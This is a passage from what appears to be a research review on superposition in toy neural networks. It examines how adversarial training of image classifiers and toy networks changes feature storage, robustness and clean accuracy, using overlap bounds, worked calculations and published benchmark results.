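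When features differ in strength, shrinking them is harder to distinguish from dropping them. Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, studied linear networks that learn to restore inputs after random noise has been added. The trained network reproduces a fraction v/(v + s²) of the input along each direction, where v is the input's average squared value in that direction and s² is the variance of the noise. It therefore reproduces strong directions almost fully and very weak ones hardly at all.

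With enough dimensions, random noise of the same magnitude as the attack would shrink Elimadi's weak features at S = 0.9 to 29% of their value and leave the strong ones at over 99%. Features at 29% would still count as kept, so this shrinkage is not enough to explain why all 70 weak features disappeared.

### When shrinkage should not happen

Adversarial training does not always shrink the weights gradually, so the comparison with ridge regression can mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a single training example in which x has length 1 and y = 1. If the prediction is a and the attack size is ε, the loss is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)², which is lowest at a = 1 if ε is below 1 and at a = 0 if ε is above 1. More generally, when there are more coefficients than training examples, adversarial training keeps a perfect fit up to a certain attack size, whereas ridge regression shrinks the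 coefficients as soon as its penalty is above zero.

A toy network with a separate dimension for every feature behaves like the single example. Let g be the squared length of each weight vector, and let the attack be a fraction f of the input's length. As a fraction of that length, the worst error is

1 − g + gf

At f = 0.1, the error is 0.10 with full-length vectors and 0.19 with g = 0.9. Shortening the vectors makes the outputs too small, and the attacker can make them even smaller. Without overlap, shrinking the weights therefore does not reduce the error under a small attack.

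Shrinkage is more likely when interference already causes errors that longer vectors would not fix, or when the attack targets features absent from the input. The brief trial by Elhage and colleagues meets the latter condition, because they attacked a random feature and most features are absent from a sparse input. Suppose that the network stores antipodal pairs and trains only on attacked inputs, each with one active feature. Without biases, its loss as a share of the input's squared length is

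(1 − g)² + 2f²g²

The left-hand term comes from the active feature, and the right-hand term comes from the false output that the attack creates. At f = 0.8, the loss is lowest when g is 0.44. The measure then gives 0.88 features per dimension, which would count as no superposition even though every feature still shares a dimension.

Its loss is 0.56, compared with 0.70 for a network that drops half of the features and shrinks the rest by the best amount. This changes how we might interpret the 80% attack used in the trial to remove superposition completely. The earlier calculation gave a similar figure but assumed full-length vectors. If the vectors can shrink, the score could fall below 1 while the pairs remain. Elhage and colleagues do not say which measure they used, so it is unclear whether this happened.

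### What the measures can detect

Elhage and colleagues also define a measure for each feature, its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature, and the denominator measures how strongly all the features together project onto its direction. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, each feature in an antipodal pair scores 1/2, each feature in a pentagon scores 2/5, and an ignored feature scores 0.

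Here is how the measures compare for the three networks from the beginning of this section, if the stored features are evenly spread:

| Measure | 100 features, squared length 1 | 100 features, squared length 0.8 | 80 features, squared length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Features with length of at least 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Dimensionality of stored features | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
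| Diagonal entries of WᵀW | all 1 | all 0.8 | 80 are 1, 20 are 0 |

Dimensionality can reveal dropped features but not uniform shrinkage, because multiplying every weight by the same number changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor. It also doesn't show the signs of the overlaps, because they are squared. A count of features above a threshold misses shrinkage that leaves them above it. A feature of length 0.01 still counts as stored, even if the network outputs only a ten-thousandth of its value.

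The full matrix WᵀW contains all of this information, including the angles. Dividing each off-diagonal entry by the lengths of its two vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them. Rotating the hidden space changes W but not WᵀW. WᵀW and the biases together determine the output for every input.

No adversarial-training study reports all of these measures:

| Study | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks |
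|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Dimensions per feature, dimensionality, WᵀW | A statement that superposition fell |
| Gorton and Lewis | Features per dimension, graphs of squared overlaps, WᵀW for one network | The same |
| Elimadi | Features per dimension, count of dropped features | The same, and average summed overlaps of kept and dropped features |

Elimadi also plots "representational power", ‖W‖²_F, but this is features per dimension multiplied by 20, so its fall is not separate evidence that the network represents less. However, dividing ‖W‖²_F by the number of kept features gives their average squared length. If this average is the same in ordinary and robust networks, dropped features account for the whole fall. If it is lower in the robust networks, the kept features have shrunk too.

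A similar check is possible for the two networks that Gorton and Lewis drew, where the robust network had half the average interference. If every feature had shrunk equally, features per dimension would also have halved. Dropping 30 of 100 equally stored features would also roughly halve the average interference, because 49% of the feature pairs would remain, but it would lower features per dimension by only 30%. This assumes that the angles between the remaining features stay the same. Gorton and Lewis do not give the features per dimension for these two networks.

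### Whether the robust toy networks are really robust

Features per dimension is calculated directly from the weights, so its fall does not depend on the strength of the attack used to test the trained network, but the claim that the network became more robust does. Gorton and Lewis used a one-step attack for both training and their main evaluation. Elimadi trained against the same kind of attack and does not report measuring vulnerability.

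A one-step attack can miss weaknesses behind inactive ReLUs. Elhage and colleagues found that the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time on extremely sparse inputs. Suppose an attack can raise the readout of an absent feature by 0.41, as in the evenly packed network at S = 0.9, and the feature's bias is −0.2. The full attack produces a false output of 0.21, but a tiny change to the input produces no output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't reveal the weakness. The small noise that Gorton and Lewis add before the gradient step may not be enough to activate the ReLU.

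Adversarial training could then lower the loss by making the biases more negative, which would hide weaknesses from the one-step attack without removing all of them. This might partly explain why the robust networks were more robust than expected from their superposition.

The gradient can also be uninformative when the ReLUs are active. If the network reconstructs an input perfectly, the loss is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. Noise creates a small error, and the gradient then points towards directions that the network amplifies, but one step may not find the worst one.

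Suppose a network with 20 hidden dimensions doubles perturbations along one input direction and passes them on unchanged along 19 others. If the noise is equal in all 20 directions, one gradient step produces an attack with 59% of the greatest possible squared error. A second step from there raises this to 95%, and a third to more than 99%. (This assumes that the same ReLUs stay open and that each new gradient, scaled to length ε, replaces the previous perturbation.) A network trained against one-step attacks could therefore keep a few strongly amplified directions that these attacks rarely exploit.

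Stevinson and colleagues attacked their linear bottleneck classifiers with 50 steps of PGD and five restarts, then compared the successful perturbations with the best ones calculated from the weights. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. In a linear network, a cosine of 0.92 means the attack shifts the margin by 92% of the maximum. But these networks had no ReLUs, which can hide gradients, and had not been adversarially trained, so the result does not show that PGD would work as well on the robust toy networks.

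A convincing test would attack the ordinary and robust toy networks with many steps of PGD, starting from random points within the allowed range. It would also start PGD from the analytic attack on each of the 100 outputs, since those attacks do not need an active ReLU. For each input, it would keep the perturbation with the largest total error. If the robust networks lost most of their advantage, the one-step attack was missing their weaknesses. Training new networks against the stronger attack would then show whether features per dimension still falls.

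### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Dropping, shrinkage and rearrangement of the features predict different results on clean inputs:

| Explanation | Squared lengths | Angles between kept features | Error when a feature appears alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | More features near 0, the rest near their former length | May widen into the freed space | Large for dropped features, little changed for the rest |
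| Shrinkage | All lower | Unchanged | A similar proportional shortfall for every feature |
| Rearrangement | Unchanged | Changed | Little change in the feature's own output |

Experimenters should compare each robust network with an ordinary one trained on the same data, because narrow networks can leave features out even without an attack. They should also report the biases, since a more negative bias can lower a feature's output even if its weight vector stays the same length. And they should measure the error when several features are active at once, because rearrangement may affect only the features that occur together.

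These measurements would show how the weights changed, but not which change made the network robust. To test shrinkage, an experimenter could shrink all the weights of an ordinary network until its features per dimension matched the robust network's, refit the biases on clean inputs, and attack both networks. If the shrunken network were just as robust, shrinkage would be enough to explain the improvement. To test dropping features, the experimenter could delete features from another copy of the ordinary network until its features per dimension matched, then compare it with the robust network in the same way.

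## How much representation robustness costs

For any number of features stored in m hidden dimensions, the total overlap between their directions has a lower limit. We can use that limit to estimate how much an attacker gains from each extra feature, and compare that gain with what the network loses by leaving the feature out.

### The least possible overlap

Suppose the network stores k features in m hidden dimensions, where k is at least m, and their weight vectors all have length 1. The matrix WᵀW then has k ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches inputs along certain perpendicular directions, add up to k. At most m of them are above zero, because there are only m hidden dimensions.

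The squared entries of the matrix add up to the same total as its squared eigenvalues. That total is smallest when m eigenvalues share the sum equally, at k/m each, which gives m(k/m)² = k²/m. The diagonal accounts for k of this, so the dot products between different features satisfy

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² ≥ k²/m − k

Shi and colleagues review this result, which comes from a classical branch of mathematics called frame theory. For m = 20 it gives:

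| Stored features k | Smallest possible sum | Sum per feature | Size of each overlap if all are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 400 | 4 | 0.20 |

Antipodal pairs meet the limit at k = 40. Twenty pairs fill the 20 dimensions, and the two features in each pair have a dot product of −1. The sum of squared dot products counts each pair twice, so it is 40. Each feature overlaps completely with its partner and not at all with the other 38. A network could also spread the same total over many small overlaps, but with the ReLU, large negative overlaps add little to the loss on sparse inputs.

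The smallest possible sum grows faster than the number of features. With 20 dimensions, the 21st feature raises it by about 1, the 41st by about 3 and the 100th by about 9. The last features added therefore cause the most interference.

Rearranging the features cannot reduce the sum by much. For 100 random directions, the sum would average 495, less than 25% above the minimum of 400. The network can go below 400 only by dropping features, shortening their weight vectors or using more dimensions.

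### What an attack gains from evenly spread overlap

Without the biases and the ReLU, a perturbation δ changes the outputs by WᵀWδ. If the features meet the overlap limit, WᵀW multiplies every perturbation in an m-dimensional space by k/m and maps perturbations at right angles to that space to zero. An attack of size ε can therefore cause a total squared error of ε²(k/m)².

The largest shift in one output is ε times the length of that output's row in WᵀW. For evenly spread features, each row has squared length k/m, so this maximum is ε√(k/m).

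| Stored features k (m = 20) | Features per dimension | Largest shift in one output | Largest total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | ε | ε² |
| 40 | 2 | 1.4ε | 4ε² |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2ε | 25ε² |

In the linear part of an evenly packed network, the perturbation that most changes one output also causes the largest total error, because each row of the matrix lies in the space that the matrix stretches most. Gorton and Lewis's objection that an attack aimed at one output may be far from the worst case for the total error therefore does not apply to this part.

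The total error grows with the square of features per dimension, but Elhage and colleagues found that measured vulnerability closely tracks features per dimension itself. The ReLU and biases can explain the difference. At k = 100, the target output contributes 5ε² to the total of 25ε², and the other 99 outputs contribute the remaining 20ε² through shifts of about 0.45ε each. When ε is 0.18, as it is for a 10% attack at density 0.1, these shifts are about 0.08, small enough for a modest negative bias to remove them wherever the feature is absent. The remaining error is mostly the target output's error, which is proportional to features per dimension.

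For antipodal pairs, the ReLU does the same job without a bias and reduces the linear part's 4ε² to 2ε².

Gorton and Lewis measured a correlation of 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. This can't be used to distinguish between the two relationships, because a number and its square also have a correlation of about 0.99 over evenly spaced values from 1 to 5. Plotting vulnerability against features per dimension and against its square would be more informative.

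When features overlap unevenly, the attacker can concentrate on the most crowded part of the hidden space. For 100 random directions in 20 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is close to 10, compared with 5 for evenly spread directions. The worst attack then causes nearly four times the total squared error, even though there are still 5 features per dimension and the total overlap is only slightly larger. Adversarial training could remove this extra vulnerability by spreading the directions evenly, without dropping any features. But ordinary toy networks may have little of it to remove, because Elhage and colleagues found that they often pack features efficiently.

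The linear calculation also predicts well which direction an attacker will choose when the outputs have ReLUs. Stevinson and colleagues added ReLUs and biases to the outputs of their toy classifiers and attacked them with PGD. The successful perturbations had an average cosine similarity with the linear optimum of 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The networks were trained without adversarial examples, so their biases had not adapted to the attack.

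### The price of leaving a feature out

Leaving a feature out adds its variance, p/3 − p²/4, to the loss, as in the example with two features. At a density of p = 0.1 this is 0.0333 − 0.0025, or about 0.031.

A feature that shares a dimension reduces the loss by less than this, because of collisions. Collisions give a pair an expected loss of p²/3, which is 0.0033 at p = 0.1, so representing the second feature reduces the loss by about 0.0275. At p = 0.3, dropping the second feature would add 0.0775 to the loss, while keeping it adds 0.03 from collisions, so representing it reduces the loss by 0.0475.

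Without the ReLU, overlap would not reduce the error, even if the network used different weights to store features and to read them back. Shi and colleagues prove that any linear readout of n independent features with equal variance and mean zero has a total error of at least n − m times that variance, which is the error from storing m features perfectly and dropping the rest.

### The attack size at which overlap stops paying

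Together, the two sides give a rough estimate of how strong an attack has to be before a network should give up overlap. The estimate does not appear in any published paper, and it ignores biases, the ReLU's filtering of the attack and interference on clean inputs.

Write c for the price of dropping a feature. If clean and attacked inputs have equal weight (α = 0.5), a network with k evenly spread features has a loss of about

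½ε²(k/m)² + (n − k)c

The attack term has a factor of ½ because it applies only to attacked inputs, while the loss from dropped features applies to both kinds of input and counts in full. Storing one more feature raises the attack term by about ε²k/m² and lowers the loss from dropped features by c. Overlap begins at k = m, where the increase is about ε²/m. If this exceeds c, no amount of overlap reduces the total loss.

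With n = 100, m = 20 and p = 0.1, that happens when ε² is above 20 × 0.031, or ε above about 0.79. A typical input has length 1.83, so the attack has to be about 43% of the input length. Below that size, the best number of features is cm²/ε², up to the 100 that exist:

| Attack, as a share of input length | Features worth storing | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | all 100 | 5 |
| 20% | about 92 | 4.6 |
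| 30% | about 41 | 2.1 |
| 40% | about 23 | 1.2 |
| 43% | 20 | 1 |

The top row does not match the experiments, in which attacks of 10% did lower features per dimension. This is probably because the estimate counts every stored feature at the full value of 0.031 and leaves out collisions on clean inputs.

At the other end, the estimate of 43% is only about half of the 80% that Elhage and colleagues needed to eliminate superposition. Part of the gap arises because the estimate inconsistently assumes that the ReLU removes all interference on clean inputs but none of the damage from an attack.

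Antipodal pairs allow a better calculation, because the effects of the ReLU and collisions are both known. Compared with 20 features at right angles, 20 pairs store 20 more features, each of which lowers the mixed loss by 0.0275, for a total of 0.55. The pairs also double the error caused by the attack, from ε² to 2ε², which adds ½ε² to the mixed loss. The two effects cancel at ε = 1.05, or 57% of the input length.

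When features are very sparse, this threshold is approximately √(2m/n) of the input length. For n = 2m it equals the full length, matching the earlier calculation in which the pairs stored every feature. With five features per dimension, it falls to 63%, because the attacker's budget grows with the length of the whole input, including features the network ignores, while the benefit from overlap comes only from the features it stores.

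An attacker who can put the whole perturbation into one dimension needs only one pair to cause an error of 2ε², so either all the pairs are worth keeping or none are. A network that drops one feature from each of ten pairs and keeps ten other pairs loses ten features but is no harder to attack in the worst case.

Elhage and colleagues, however, attacked a feature chosen at random. Most random attacks miss the stored features. If attacks on dropped features do no damage, each additional pair adds a little to the expected error, and the threshold rises to about 74% of the input length at p = 0.1 and 82% for very sparse features, whatever the size of the network. That is close to the 80% they reported, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because they don't give the density for the trial or say whether they mixed in clean inputs. Their formula would also still produce an attack direction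 for a feature with a tiny but nonzero weight vector.

### What dropped features cost on clean inputs

Consider again 100 features in 20 dimensions, with no interference except within antipodal pairs. The clean loss adds up the price of the dropped features and the cost of collisions in the pairs that remain:

| Stored features | Arrangement | Clean loss at p = 0.1 | Clean loss at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
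| 40 | 20 pairs | 1.92 | 5.25 |
| 30 | 10 pairs, 10 alone | 2.19 | 5.73 |
| 20 | 20 alone | 2.47 | 6.20 |

At p = 0.1, a drop from 2 features per dimension to 1.5 therefore raises clean loss by 14%, and a drop to 1 raises it by 29%. At p = 0.3, the increases are 9% and 18%. Reducing overlap raises loss by a larger percentage when features are sparse, because sparse features are rarely active at the same time and so interfere little when they share dimensions.

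The same fall in features per dimension can raise clean loss much less if the network shrinks its weight vectors instead of dropping features. If all 40 features stay in their pairs and the squared lengths of their vectors fall from 1 to 0.75, the measure again drops from 2 to 1.5. Without biases, clean loss at p = 0.1 then rises by about 0.09, compared with 0.28 when ten features disappear. Shrinking the vectors doesn't necessarily make the network more robust than dropping features does.

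So features per dimension cannot be converted directly into lost performance. Comparing the clean loss of each robust network with that of an ordinary network trained at the same density would measure the lost performance directly.

### Classifiers with enough dimensions

Stevinson and colleagues' toy classifiers resisted all 1,000 attacks at each size when they had as many dimensions as classes. Changing such a network's answer takes the same perturbation as changing which answer is correct. If only class A has evidence, with value x, an attacker has to lower it by x/2 and raise the evidence for class B by x/2, and the input then contains equal evidence for both classes.

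Robust accuracy was still only 92.0% for five classes in five dimensions, because this measure appears to count any change from the original label as an error, even if the true answer has changed too. When two classes are nearly tied, a small perturbation can change which one is correct.

Stevinson and colleagues drew two conclusions from varying the number of classes and dimensions. Robust accuracy falls as classes per dimension rise at a fixed width, and it rises with width at a fixed number of classes per dimension. Their own figures already contradict the claim about width where there is one class per dimension. An independent replication supports the claim about classes per dimension but gives only weak support to the one about width:

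| Classes per dimension | Replication, m = 2 | Replication, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 18.7% | 30.1% |

In the replication, the wider network is clearly ahead only at four classes per dimension, while in the original results it was also ahead at two and three. The replication trained its networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. It also used attacks with random starting points and five restarts, which the paper describes but the released code lacks. The stronger attack probably explains why the wider networks did worse than in the original.

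Geometry may explain why width matters more in networks with more classes per dimension. With two classes per dimension, networks of either width can arrange their classes in antipodal pairs, with the nearest classes 90° apart. With three per dimension, the nearest of six classes in a plane can be at most 60° apart, but 15 classes in five dimensions can all be at least 78° apart. Having more classes works against the wider network's extra separation, because more of them can score nearly as high as the correct class.

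The comparison that separates the effect of overlap from that of the number of classes still holds in the replication. Robust accuracy was 18.7% for eight classes in two dimensions and 70.5% for ten classes in five dimensions.

### Paying with width

Stevinson and colleagues removed overlap by giving the network as many dimensions as classes. Shi and colleagues point out that this changes the width relative to the number of classes, so the result is not an overlap-free version of a network with more features than dimensions. Such a network can avoid overlap only by dropping features. The experiment shows the effect of extra capacity, but not how much robustness a network could gain at its original width.

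Representing fewer features or adding dimensions reduces the error an attack can cause. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the linear part of an attack causes a total squared error of 25ε². Dropping 50 features reduces this to 6.25ε², and so does doubling the width to 40. Dropping the features loses half of the total variance in the input, while doubling the width keeps every feature but increases the weight matrix from 2,000 numbers to 4,000. Removing all overlap while keeping every feature would take 100 dimensions and 10,000 weights.

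Image classifiers show how valuable overlap can be at a fixed width. Stevinson and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with a bottleneck before the output layer. With 20 dimensions for the 100 classes, it reached a clean accuracy of 83.1%, compared with 83.2% with 100 dimensions. If the class directions in the narrow network had to be at right angles, only 20 classes could have one. With equally common classes, a network that never predicted the other 80 could not get above 20%.

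A wider layer helps only if the network uses the extra dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 in a vision transformer with 384 dimensions. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance in its representation fell from 29 to 6, fewer than the ten classes.

Even when a network does use the dimensions, reducing overlap in one layer may add very little robustness. Stevinson and colleagues widened the bottleneck of a CIFAR-10 vision transformer from 2 dimensions to 10. The average absolute cosine between class directions fell from about 0.6 to 0.12, and clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. But accuracy under an attack of 2/255 per pixel rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. These transformers were not adversarially trained, and an attacker could still exploit every layer before the bottleneck.

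## Whether lost capacity explains lost clean accuracy

Adversarially trained image classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary images than classifiers of the same design with ordinary training. Papers on robust training rarely show how many more, because they usually compare a new robust network only with earlier robust ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made the missing comparison for the 186 robust networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every network with the same set of four attacks. The newest network there dates from 2024. These are the most robust network in each category and the average clean loss:

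| Images and attack limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network of any design | Average loss against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points (10 networks) |
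| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points (30 networks) |

The last column is the fairest measure of how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, but it probably understates the loss. Bunzel took the accuracies for ordinarily trained networks from published papers and model collections, and for ImageNet chose the original training recipes over later improved ones. About a quarter of the robust networks in the largest CIFAR-10 category also used extra training data.

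The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. An explanation of the loss should therefore also explain why it has shrunk.

### The explanation from lost capacity

According to the capacity explanation, adversarial training reduces superposition, so the network loses features, including some that helped it classify ordinary images. If this is right, a network wide enough to store every useful feature without overlap should lose no clean accuracy.

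Overlap can be valuable, as it was in the CIFAR-100 classifier with a 20-dimensional bottleneck. But nobody has shown that adversarial training removes this kind of benefit in a real classifier.

Elhage and colleagues predicted a link between robustness and lost capacity. Gorton and Lewis write that if robustness requires less superposition, it "fundamentally reduces model capacity". They cannot directly change superposition in a real network, so they acknowledge that it may not be the only cause of adversarial examples. Superposition's share of the lost accuracy is therefore unknown. The published toy results do not include how much clean loss rises in the robust networks, so they cannot be used to estimate that share either.

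### A trade-off that extra width cannot remove

Some data may prevent any classifier from having both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues described earlier, one strong feature predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, and the weak features together are almost always correct unless an attacker reverses them.

Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit for every possible classifier on this data. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong and disagrees with the weak ones. In 95% of attacked inputs, the strong feature is right and disagrees with the weak ones, because the attacker has reversed them. These two kinds of input look exactly alike, so the classifier has to side with the same features in both. Siding with the weak features gains the 5% of clean inputs and loses the 95% of attacked ones. Each point of clean accuracy above 95%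 therefore costs 19 points of robust accuracy:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

The limit follows from the inputs alone. A network with unlimited width and unlimited training data would face the same choice.

Researchers disagree about whether accuracy and robustness inherently conflict for photographs. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that an accurate and robust classifier must exist, because researchers choose perturbations too small for people to notice, and people can classify both the original and the perturbed image. Tsipras and colleagues had already responded to this argument by pointing out that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features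 that people ignore.

A small human study weakens the objection further. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed three members of the research team and GPT-4 the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best robust network misclassified under attack. These reviewers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like a different one. If people classified all the other attacked test images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%.

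The usual CIFAR-10 attack, 8/255 per pixel, sometimes changes what a person sees. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the attacks used in training do this too. A network might then have to learn the label "horse" for an image that now looks like a cat, which could reduce its accuracy on real cats. But three people from one research team are a small sample, and the study does not measure how much such images reduce clean accuracy.

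### Too little data

Adversarial training can also lower clean accuracy when an accurate and robust solution exists and the model has enough capacity to represent it. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with a linear model with three coefficients. Training picks the coefficients with the lowest sum of squares among those that fit every example exactly.

Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Training gives (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in the first coefficient. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, forces the first two coefficients to add up to 1. The smallest such pair is ½ and ½, which improves the first coefficient but makes the second wrong. If the second input coordinate has ten times the variance of the first, the squared error on new data rises from 1 to 2.75 times the first coordinate's variance.

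The model got worse after learning from a correct example because that example alone did not determine both coefficients. One more example, such as (0, 1, 0) with its correct output, would determine them and reduce the error to zero. In adversarial training, the added examples are the perturbed copies, which can push a network to fit fine local detail at the expense of the broad pattern until it has enough data to fit both.

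Raghunathan and colleagues tested a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a new network then trains adversarially on both these and the original images. They prove that in linear regression without noise, this never increases the clean error. They also tried it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional images, using the same architecture and attack size throughout:

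| Training | Clean accuracy, original images | Clean accuracy, with additional images | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, with additional images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.3% | 91.8% | 45.8% | 58.5% |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 84.0% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 63.1% |

TRADES is a version of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The additional images reduced the loss of clean accuracy, measured against ordinary training on the same images, by about 40% with both versions, from 7.9 points to 4.6 with PGD and from 11.2 to 6.7 with TRADES.

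Robust self-training also puts clean images into the training loss, which could raise clean accuracy by itself. When Tsipras and colleagues made half of each batch clean, a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, but its robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. In the experiments with additional images, both accuracies rose, so mixing clean and attacked images cannot be the whole explanation.

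### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about experiments that change only one thing:

| Explanation | Wider network | More data | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost capacity | Clean loss shrinks towards zero | Little change once the network has learned its features | Clean loss grows, most of all in narrow networks |
| Predictive but fragile features | No change once the network is wide enough to use the features | Clean loss remains | Clean loss grows as the attacker can reverse more features |
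| Limited data | No definite prediction | Clean loss shrinks towards zero | Clean loss grows, and removing it takes more data |

Changing the attack size is the least informative experiment, because all three explanations predict that training against larger attacks will lower clean accuracy more. Tsipras and colleagues found this pattern in their CIFAR-10 network, where training against attacks of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 2.6, 5.7 and 12.6 points.

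The average loss of clean accuracy in Bunzel's comparison is nearly twice as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. Lost capacity could explain this, because a network with 100 classes has to fit more features into the same width. But CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training images per class, and finer distinctions between classes may depend on more fragile features, so this comparison does not help much either.

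The type of attack matters too. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a narrow network to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts of the image. Robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, so robustness does not always use up capacity that the network needs for clean images. But this is only weak evidence against the capacity explanation, because a rotation does not exploit small overlaps between features the way a worst-case change to the pixels does.

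### Evidence from changing the width

Two of the studies allow a rough test of width. The CIFAR-10 network of Tsipras and colleagues has between 16 and 64 filters in its layers. WideResNet-28-10, which Raghunathan and colleagues used, has about the same depth and up to ten times as many filters. Both groups trained with PGD attacks of 8/255:

| | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean errors after ordinary training | 7.8% | 4.8% |
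| Clean errors after adversarial training | 20.4% | 12.7% |
| Difference | 12.6 points | 7.9 points |
| Ratio | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The difference in clean error between adversarial and standard training is smaller in the wide network, as the capacity explanation predicts. But the ratio of the two error rates stays the same, because the wide network makes 38% fewer errors than the narrow one under both kinds of training. If adversarial training had made dimensions especially scarce, extra width should have reduced the robust network's errors by a larger percentage.

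Additional data helped the adversarially trained networks more than the ordinary one. With 500,000 additional images, the ordinary network's errors fell by 25%, while those of the adversarially trained networks fell by 35% with PGD and 36% with TRADES. On this comparison, data explains more of the lost clean accuracy than width does. The comparison is rough, since the networks come from different research groups and the details of training may differ.

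Even a clear benefit from width would not show that superposition caused the loss of accuracy. A robust classifier may need a more complicated boundary between classes, and a small network may be unable to compute it however many features it stores. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that limited expressiveness fully explains the loss, because deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images perfectly. But a network can memorise the labels of a fixed set of images and still misclassify new images after small perturbations.

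Estimates of the number of features also fit the capacity explanation poorly. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Xing and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by about 12 points. Bereska and colleagues estimated that adversarial training increases the number of features in the late layers of the same architecture. If their estimate is right, any shortage of features must be in the early layers, where they found a decrease.

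### Evidence from changing the data

Studies seem to conflict on how the number of training images affects the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are few images, especially of handwritten digits, and that the drop appears only as the training set grows.

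Both patterns could be part of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues report that Min and colleagues (2020) proved this for simple models under weak attacks, where the loss of clean accuracy first grows with more data, then shrinks and eventually vanishes. When attacks are strong enough to change the true answer, the loss remains even with unlimited data. Attacks of 8/255 change what people see in some images, so more data may recover only part of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.

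Bartoldson and colleagues have taken data much further than the earlier studies, using images from generative models. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the resulting loss with formulas such as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. The term with N shrinks as the network grows, and the term with D shrinks as the data grows. The constant E is what remains with an unlimited network and unlimited data of the same quality.

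These terms loosely correspond to the three explanations. Bartoldson and colleagues find that, with good synthetic data, extra computation is best used to increase N and D at about the same rate. Their fitted exponents imply that the size term at the best setting is about 0.9 times the data term, so limited model size and limited data add about equally to the loss. With perfect synthetic data and far more computation than they used, the formula predicts a loss of 0.53, of which 0.48 is the constant E.

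We would expect a large constant if much of the trade-off cannot be removed. However, L combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for changes under attack, so the constant may come mostly from the attacks. The number of parameters depends on depth as well as width. Fitting the same formula separately to the clean loss of ordinary networks and of robust networks would show which term accounts for the difference.

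Bartoldson and colleagues used these results to build a network with 79 million parameters that reached 93.1% clean and 71.6% robust accuracy. It was about a point more robust than the previous best network, which had 267 million parameters and used the same amount of training computation. The smaller network had trained on more data, so the older one had not been short of parameters. A larger network trained on 500 million images reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. Even with this much data, its clean accuracy was 2.3 points below the 96.0% that an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches without synthetic images.

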